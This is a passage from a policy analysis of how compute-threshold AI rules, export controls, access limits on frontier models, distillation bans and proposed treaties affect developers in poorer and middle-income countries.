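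The first responses to the new rule have come mostly from lawyers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest, and recommends using the comment period to challenge the limit and the way BIS adds up linked sites. Jones Day advises suppliers and data centres to review their procedures. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The largest cloud companies do not appear to have said publicly yet which customers they will drop.

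When regulators tightened customer checks on banks after 2010, many large banks closed the accounts of smaller banks in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific because checking them cost more than the accounts earned. Data centre operators could respond to cloud customer checks in the same way. A Congolese university that wants eight H100s for a month would pay about $10,000. That is too little to cover a lawyer's opinion on whether the rules apply to the university, so the cheapest safe choice would be to refuse. By contrast, a Chinese technology group that spends $50 million a year would be worth a licence application.

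Some latecomers would lose a supplier as well. A Chinese cloud company that rents capacity in South-East Asia and resells it to Indonesian start-ups is a covered company, whoever its customers are. The start-ups would have to move to an American or local provider. They might consider clouds that run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using those chips risks breaking American export rules.

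If Malaysian data centres lose part of their Chinese business in February, they will need new tenants quickly, and a developer from Bangladesh or Kenya could get a good price. On the earlier estimates, a tenth of the capacity that Chinese customers are said to use in Malaysia could power 39,000 to 54,000 H100s. Large Western cloud companies may take that space first, and Malaysian operators would still lose income. But the rule might make renting cheaper for a while for developers with no covered owners, customers or partners, though they would have to complete some paperwork.

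## Access to frontier models and open weights

Most latecomers adapt other developers' models or pay to use them, so a rule that binds only frontier developers can still affect a Kenyan bank or a Chilean university by changing what those developers sell, publish or withhold.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. Users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A developer or a government can cut off access to a closed model overnight, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

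### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US government used export-control powers to order the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut the models off for every customer to ensure compliance. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

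Few customers can have built much on three-day-old models, so the direct harm to latecomers was probably small, but the precedent matters more. The order applied to two named products, not to every model above some compute level, and it covered Kenyan as well as Chinese nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation and tells AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If companies build such controls, the next order could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, and so would be easier to issue.

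### Law, safety policy and commercial interest

Companies also limit access without being ordered to. Anthropic offers an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, but most countries are still left out.

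Providers also refuse companies because of who owns them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* describes the change as the first of its kind at a major American AI company. Under this rule, a Zambian subsidiary of a Chinese group loses access wherever it operates, while a Zambian firm with a 30% Chinese shareholder probably keeps it. Anthropic gives security reasons, such as Chinese laws that can compel companies to share data. It also says that these customers could use its models to improve their own models and compete with American companies.

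OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs.

| Limit | Who loses access | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | Law (export control) |
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic has not selected | Voluntary safety policy |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, since September 2025 | Companies majority-owned from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Company policy, for security and commercial reasons |
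| Bans on training competitors on outputs | Developers whose models compete with the provider's | Mainly commercial interest |

None of these limits uses a compute threshold, so raising or lowering one would not change them.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, sees a wider trend of governments wanting a say in who may use frontier systems and which capabilities stay restricted.

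### Distillation

The ban on training with outputs affects latecomers most directly, because it rules out distillation, one of their cheapest ways to catch up. In distillation, a developer has a stronger model (the teacher) answer a large set of questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the rest. A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone, and a customer of a closed model usually can't see them all.

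Suppose a teacher with 50 billion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens for a student with 8 billion. The operation counts used earlier give:

- writing: 2 × (50 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 10^22 FLOP
- training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

The total is about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $19,000 of chip rental on the earlier assumptions. Generating text usually uses chips less fully than training does, so the actual cost might be several times higher. But pre-training the same student model on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly fifty times as much. Distillation doesn't replace that pre-training, but a developer can skip it by starting from a small open-weight model that has already been pre-trained.

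Using a strong model saves developers expert labor as well as compute. A small team in Chennai could not easily pay experts to write a million worked solutions in Tamil, but a strong model can draft them in days.

Providers' complaint is understandable, because a student model can undercut a teacher model whose developer paid for the research. But the ban's scope is unclear. A Tamil chatbot sold to a state government might well compete with Claude, while a tool that recognises crop diseases probably doesn't. The ban is also hard to enforce, because there is no reliable way to tell which model wrote a text. It therefore constrains open developers most. The Apertus team in Switzerland, for example, publishes its training data, so anyone could spot a forbidden source.

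Many open-weight models have licences that allow distillation, so a latecomer can legally distil from one of those instead. The effect of the bans on a latecomer therefore depends on how good those models are.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The comparison is lenient, because the open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of resampled versions of the scores. The gap is six months if the open model's central score has to be higher.

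For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

The true gap may be larger, partly because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Open-weight models also do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would turn four months into seven or eight. Its private comparisons are also flawed, because testers often run Chinese models on outside hosts that may degrade them. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the standard tests are too simple because they don't let models use the coding software their developers trained them with.

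A different method gives a similar figure. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model, Fable 5, had already reached 60, so a short delay can coincide with a wide difference in ability.

In AISI's separate tests of cyber skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's February model on narrow tasks and Anthropic's November model on longer simulated attacks, which puts it four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

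| Measured by | Date | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months (earlier 6–10) |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

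For most purposes, a delay of a few months matters little. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have been lucrative for Anthropic.

Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish most of the leading open-weight models. OpenAI and Google have also published some, such as gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. American restrictions probably helped create the supply of Chinese models. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, and RTÉ reports that their absence spurred Chinese companies to build their own models. A Brazilian team that is not allowed to distil from Claude can now distil from those models instead.

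### Have threshold laws closed any model?

There is no documented case of a developer withholding weights or leaving a market because of a compute threshold, though some cases look similar. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, gave companies based in the EU no rights to its image-reading models. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its dispute was mainly over data-protection law, and the EU's duties for systemic-risk models began nearly a year later. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The United Kingdom has no threshold law, so thresholds can't fully explain these exclusions.

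Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but released Muse Spark, in April 2026, only through an API. Compute-threshold laws give a company little reason to switch from open to closed models, since the American ones impose the same duties on both. A simpler explanation is that Meta wants to sell access to a model that competitors cannot copy.

The absence of cases is limited evidence because thresholds have hardly applied to the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI's estimates for six of them, published between July 2025 and April 2026, range from 4.2 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, all below the European threshold for systemic risk. The highest estimate, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is only 3% below the threshold. It is too rough to show which side the model is on, so it is not good evidence that DeepSeek deliberately stopped short. DeepSeek published the model's weights even though it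 was close to the threshold.

The EU's rules could reduce the supply of open weights as open-weight developers move past 10^25 FLOP, where the open-source exemptions end. Some of the duties that apply above that threshold are poorly suited to open weights. A company can fix a dangerous flaw in a closed model for everyone, but once it has published a model's weights, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. A cautious developer might well prefer to sell access instead. Enforcement is so recent that few developers have yet had to choose.

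### China's draft licence for model weights

The most direct threat to open weights from a compute threshold comes from an export-control proposal in China. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

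- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten

ChinaTalk reads this part of the draft mainly as protection of intellectual property, not as a safety measure.

The compute test would cover no models today, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. The parameter test already covers four models, including Kimi K3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters. That Qwen model has about 95 billion active parameters, so Alibaba would need some 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, estimating compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens. The ranking test is the broadest, because the draft names no ranking body and counts narrow categories such as training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives.

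China's draft export controls exclude technology that is already public, and they were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Kimi K3 would therefore stay available, and ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to rush out new models before the rules become final. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by a Beijing law firm, says the ministries also plan automatic licences for open-source releases, but warns companies not to treat these as exemptions yet.

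One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register before licensing the listed technologies, including model weights, abroad. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the scope of this duty is unsettled, so it is uncertain whether posting weights online requires registration.

Indian businesses face uncertainty over future releases from companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The proposed controls would not cover API access, so those businesses could still use the models but might not be able to download them.

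The parameter test alone would have little effect on most latecomers. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs 2.4 terabytes of memory, or thirty H100s with 80 gigabytes each. In practice, that takes four eight-chip servers, which together cost $1 million to $1.6 million, so a typical university would choose a smaller model. Latecomers worry more about the ranking test, because it could cover a small model that leads in one category.

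### Who pays for upstream rules

Critics of thresholds argue that rules on frontier developers also hurt latecomers, through higher prices, later releases and fewer open models. The effect on prices is almost certainly negligible. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Compliance at $5 million a year, the higher of the two figures assumed earlier, would take less than 0.01% of that revenue. Passing on the whole cost would add about a sixth of a cent to a $20 monthly subscription.

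Delay and withheld weights are more serious possibilities, especially for developers that give their models away and earn no revenue from them. Defenders of thresholds can reply that open models keep appearing. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026, nearly a year after the European duties began. Epoch AI's general measure of the lag rose from three months to four, but nothing in it indicates that regulation was the cause, and the increase is smaller than the gap between its lenient and strict tests.

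They also reply that the functions developers withhold are dangerous. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can do the same. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

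This reply has a weakness, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A Kenyan bank outside Project Glasswing may have to wait several months for an open model with similar ability, and criminals get that model on the same day. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach in 2026. It also quotes a critic who thinks openness favours attackers, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If the critic is right, poorer countries have reason to want tighter limits on open releases and better access to the restricted defensive tools. Either way, the problem comes from companies' release policies and would exist without threshold laws.

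### The access bargain

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher accepts thresholds but argues that they are not enough. He distinguishes three things that governments call sovereign AI: control over infrastructure, the ability to train frontier models, and the freedom to write national rules. He thinks only extreme risks need a binding global agreement, which would cover models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond what existed before. Every latecomer model discussed so far would be exempt, though South Korea's planned model could be covered if it grew past 10^26 FLOP.

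Stauffacher argues that most countries would still refuse to sign if the leaders seemed to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The agreement would therefore have to promise access, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology. Many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise, so Stauffacher wants real funding early. He proposes helping countries adapt open models, pooling computing power regionally and funding open models such as Apertus as public goods. Cai and Guan, in their report on the Global South, also list open models among the few issues on which they expect developing countries to work together.

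Stauffacher also sees downloaded models as protection against attacks on data centres. He reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers would not lose it in such an attack.

The two parts of his bargain could eventually conflict. He wants the same duties for open and closed models above the threshold, but a developer that has published its weights cannot monitor or withdraw them. If open models are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, either the duties would have to be light enough for their developers to meet, or poorer countries would lose access to the newest open models.

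The governments that would have to promise access are also restricting it. The United States cut off every foreign user of two models in June 2026, and China may soon require licences for its best weights. Neither action would breach an agreement that covered only extreme risks. An access promise would help latecomers only if it limited those governments' use of export controls, a much stronger commitment than a threshold treaty normally requires.

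## Rules that could keep an exemption for latecomers credible

A government can promise latecomers access or exempt them from safety rules, then later reverse either decision. This is a commitment problem, because the government will be tempted to break its promise and the latecomers who relied on it cannot stop it. A regulator may sincerely want to exempt small developers in 2026, but if a small model helps somebody attack a hospital in 2029, the regulator will want to cover small developers too, and latecomers can foresee this.

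An exemption that can disappear is worth less to anyone who has to plan ahead. Suppose a country needs five exempt years to build up a laboratory. If it has a 10% chance of losing the exemption each year, it can expect about 3.7 full years. At 30% it can expect 1.9. Almost everyone with the power to end an exemption is outside the countries that depend on it:

| Source of the exemption | Who can end it | How quickly | Latecomers' say |
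|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or enough member governments object | At least three months for a general change | EU members only |
| American state laws | Each state's legislature | As long as a new statute takes | None |
| US export rules | The Commerce Department | Immediately, as in November 2026 | Comments afterwards |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The council, where the United States and China have vetoes | Immediately, for up to 30 days, by order of the technical body's head | Proposals, but no vote outside the council |

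### A cheap model with dangerous abilities

Several designs could make an exemption harder to withdraw. They also have to deal with a dangerous model that somebody trained cheaply.

Suppose a public laboratory in a middle power such as Switzerland or Brazil trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using about 1,600 H100s for 90 days at a rental cost of $6 million. The model turns out to match last year's best models at finding software flaws or helping with biological weapons, and the laboratory plans to publish the weights.

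This is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that leading open-weight models have used about this much compute, and open models are only months behind the leaders in cyber skills. The laboratory would need very good methods or a stronger model to learn from, but not more chips.

The model's training compute is half the EU's systemic-risk threshold and one-twentieth of the American and Korean thresholds. Under present law, only the European Commission could impose frontier duties on it, by designating it individually.

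### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold rises with the largest training run, so no one has to amend it. Heim and Koessler describe one set at a tenth of the compute used in that run, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. The laboratory's model used a tenth of that. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models covered each year under such a threshold would stay roughly constant.

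The protection has two weak points. It depends on knowing the size of the largest training run, which leading companies increasingly keep secret. The threshold also stops rising if the largest run stops growing, and a laboratory that tripled its compute every year would then reach it in about two years.

A threshold that rises every year would exempt dangerous models, and more of them over time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in the largest training run, which uses ten times the threshold. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year while the threshold rises fivefold, the ratio between them shrinks 15-fold a year. Models with the ability could qualify for the exemption after about ten months (log 10 ÷ log 15 years).

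Stauffacher's proposed agreement has a similar gap, because the laboratory's model meets neither the agreement's compute test nor its capability test. Yet he argues that safety rules should follow "what systems can do, not who built them", which implies that the laboratory should have the same duties as the company whose model it has matched.

### Triggers based on the firm

Lawmakers could regulate large companies instead of large models. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer a sample clause covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, outperformed many frontier models in coding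 and mathematics, but would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed bill.

Companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would need to revise this trigger less often. That should reassure latecomers, since each revision is a chance to lower it. The laboratory spends about $19 million, or 2% of the sample figure, if its programme costs three times its chip rental, as assumed earlier. Unlike the American revenue tests, a spending test would not count an Indian conglomerate's income from steel.

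The trigger is less clear for state-backed projects. Companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that banking regulators already treat firms under common control as one. If applied to governments, that test might combine the spending of every laboratory a ministry funds. South Korea's planned frontier project could cross the threshold by itself if it spent the state's $3.48 billion over three years.

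A dangerous model built by an exempt firm could escape the rules completely. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Separate rules might work while only a few firms were building such models, but they doubt this would last. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between governments. They think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified, including the use of frontier models for defence. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, such defences are more promising against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

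### Capability tests below the compute threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would filter models by compute first, then use their measured abilities to decide which need extra safety measures. Ideally, they would base that decision on the risk itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But estimates of the risks from AI are still too unreliable for this approach.

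A regulator could extend this approach to latecomers by setting a low compute threshold, say 10^24 FLOP, and giving every model above it a short set of tests in biology and cyber skills. Further duties would apply only to models that scored well, including the laboratory's.

Most of the national models described earlier would also need testing. If testing cost $1 million a year, the lower compliance figure assumed earlier, it would add about 5% to the laboratory's budget and 27% to the budget of a 10^24 FLOP programme.

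A short test might be enough for most models. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it cannot do a dangerous task in a test, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can. A model could answer questions about biology, for example, and still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. A short test could therefore clear an ordinary Hindi or Portuguese model, and examiners could spend their time on the few that remained.

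Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. This problem is serious when developers test their own models, but less so when an outside body runs a fixed set of tests. Few latecomers have such a body of their own. Whoever chooses the tests and the pass marks could also narrow the exemption without amending any law.

The result should also depend on what people can already download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises comparing a model with a suitable base case to see how much risk it adds. If an open model with the same ability is already available, as is quite likely for cyber skills, the laboratory's weights add little risk. But if the leaders have kept the ability behind their own safeguards, the laboratory would be giving it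 to everyone for the first time. The paper also recommends a margin of safety when estimates are uncertain, so a doubtful case would probably go against the laboratory.

### Amendment only with latecomers' votes

A treaty could let latecomers block any reduction in the threshold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent. Under changes agreed in 1990, if the parties cannot reach consensus on tightening the controls, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

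The AI treaties proposed so far offer latecomers much less. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review the ban's threshold every year, so latecomers could be heard but might not have a veto. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the members of NATO and China would sign first, which leaves out South Korea, Switzerland, India, Brazil and the UAE. The signatories would all have to agree on the conditions for raising the limit, though Finke suggests that the consent of a designated subset could be enough if unanimity seemed too unlikely. A latecomer that joined later might have no part in the decision.

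Other latecomers with voting rights might well vote to cover the laboratory, since its published model could harm Brazil or Kenya as easily as the United States. The greater difficulty is speed, because the laboratory can publish its weights in an afternoon. A treaty could keep an emergency power like the 30-day one in MIRI's draft but let a majority of latecomers end the emergency early.

More votes also make an agreement harder to reach. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that if development spreads, negotiators will have more countries to satisfy, and the United States and China could no longer count on bringing their allies along. This design works only in treaties. Brazil, for example, has no vote in the European Commission or the US Commerce Department and is unlikely to get one.

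### Expiry dates

Finke recommends that a cap on training compute end after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

An expiry date helps latecomers if the cap ends unless they agree to renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Since then, states without nuclear weapons have been unable to withhold renewal to make the nuclear powers meet their obligations. A treaty with no withdrawal clause can be even worse for latecomers. Finke points out that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country normally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it.

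The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a rising power may respond to a limit that fixes its rank. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

Expiry dates can also favor the leaders. Finke notes that developers who expect a cap to end can use its last months to prepare for larger runs. The leaders own most of the chips, so they would be best placed when the cap ended. Finke also includes a right to withdraw from the agreement at four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside it that is far behind acquires enough chips to train at the limit. A latecomer's success in acquiring chips could therefore end the agreement.

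An exemption could also have a guaranteed term. Five years would suit a new laboratory, but if the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^23 at the end. The regulator would then have promised to exempt a laboratory with far more compute than the ability requires. Over two years the requirement would fall only to 1.1 × 10^25, still above the laboratory's total. If it fell tenfold a year, even a two-year promise would be too long.

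### Access in return for accepting limits

Latecomers might accept limits if they got something reliable in return. Clare, Manning and Dennis write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that leading countries could share the resources for building AI, access to AI systems, and profits. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would share the first of these by trading chips for safeguards. A country that lost access to chips could regain it by complying.

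Belfield notes that countries cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips, because new generations soon make them obsolete. This makes the bargain easy to enforce against a latecomer, whose supply stops if it breaks the rules. The bargain offers no comparable way to penalize an exporter that stops supplying chips for its own reasons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) warns that states dependent on American or Chinese systems could face service restrictions or lose access to the most advanced capabilities. It recommends that middle-sized economies combine their resources to depend less on either.

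Downloaded weights, delivered chips and money already in a fund are safer for a latecomer than API access because they are harder to take back. A treaty could also make latecomers' duties depend on receiving the promised access. A similar clause in the Montreal Protocol recognises that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations depends on financial help and technology transfer. If an AI treaty suspended latecomers' limits whenever promised access stopped, the leaders would have a reason to keep supplying it.

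Giving the laboratory money and computing power would not detect a dangerous model, but the parties could offer both in exchange for the laboratory keeping its model on its own servers instead of publishing it. Replacing the programme's whole $19 million budget would take about 0.6% of the $3 billion fund that António Guterres proposed. The laboratory might still refuse, since a public project of this kind often exists to give its model away.

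Inspectors would have to check what each side did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that poorer countries may get verification systems they "can use but cannot govern". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the leading international proposals depend on technical tools that are not yet good enough, such as reliable on-chip metering.

### Which aim should give way

| Design | Does it protect latecomers? | Does it catch the laboratory's model? |
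|---|---|---|
| Frontier-relative threshold | Yes, while the frontier grows | No |
| $1 billion spending trigger | Yes, until they spend that much | No |
| Capability tests above 10^24 FLOP | Partly, since many need testing but few take on duties | Yes, if the tests work |
| Latecomers' votes | Yes, but only in a treaty | Only if latecomers agree to cover it |
| Guaranteed term | Until it ends | Not before then |
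| Access for limits | While access lasts | Only through the limits it pays for |

The frontier-relative threshold and the spending trigger protect latecomers because they ignore what small models can do. This conflict is not a drafting error. Suppose a dangerous ability needs C FLOP today, the requirement falls by a factor g every year, and the law permanently exempts everything below E. Small developers can reach the ability without leaving the exemption after:

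years = log(C ÷ E) ÷ log(g)

If C is 10^26 and E is 10^25, that takes 2.1 years with a threefold fall each year, or one year with a tenfold fall. From then on, the government has to either break its promise or leave dangerous models exempt, unless small models never become dangerous or defences improve quickly enough.

MIRI puts safety first, and its treaty would prohibit the laboratory's training run outright. Raman and colleagues also want to err on the side of safety when data are scarce, but they do not propose such a ban. *The Open-Weight Paradox* leans the other way, arguing that restricting open models may make the world less safe. Stauffacher argues that avoiding outcomes that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country. The argument is persuasive about catastrophe itself, but less so about the inspections and limits needed to prevent it.

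The permanent exemption seems the better one to give up, because a published model that helps people make weapons would endanger other latecomers too, many of which have weak hospitals and poor computer security. But a government could give up only a small part of it by permanently exempting latecomers from audits, safety frameworks and other general duties, while forbidding anyone to publish a model shown by a specified test to have dangerous biological or cyber abilities. A latecomer could still train such a model and offer it through an API with safeguards, on the same terms as a company that reached the same ability a year earlier. Latecomers' votes would be most useful for controlling which tests are added to the list.

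The narrower promise still has drawbacks. Someone has to test models that the general rules don't cover, and a government that wanted the dangerous ability for itself could refuse. A laboratory that exists to publish open models would also lose more than a company that already sells access.

### What governments and institutions have proposed

Sharing benefits is the most common idea in international proposals. Guterres's fund is one example. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. It also proposes controlled transfers of computing power and algorithms, modelled on the World Trade Organization's technology-transfer rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines economic redistribution and technology transfer with measures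 to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. The laboratory might therefore get help with nearly everything except the ability that made its model dangerous.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can set a binding threshold. Stauffacher would have the panel review a threshold on a fixed schedule and use the dialogue to negotiate access in return. An article in UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, questions whether a comprehensive treaty is realistic and describes a coalition of major powers agreeing on thresholds as more promising. It also calls for rules with explicit review cycles, but in such a coalition the major powers would conduct the reviews, not the latecomers.

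Support for testing is growing, but the 22 leaders who called for mandatory tests in September 2026 meant tests of advanced models, and the laboratory's model might not count as one. In Europe, the Commission's power to designate individual models is the closest existing equivalent to a capability test below a threshold. The EU's July 2026 amendments did not tie its compute threshold to the frontier. Legislators have taken company size into account mainly through the $500 million revenue tests in American state laws.

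Latecomers' governments do not appear to have demanded a veto over lower thresholds at the UN or the AI summits, perhaps because they have more urgent priorities. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, many countries in the Global South care most about getting infrastructure, data and computing power, and middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology.
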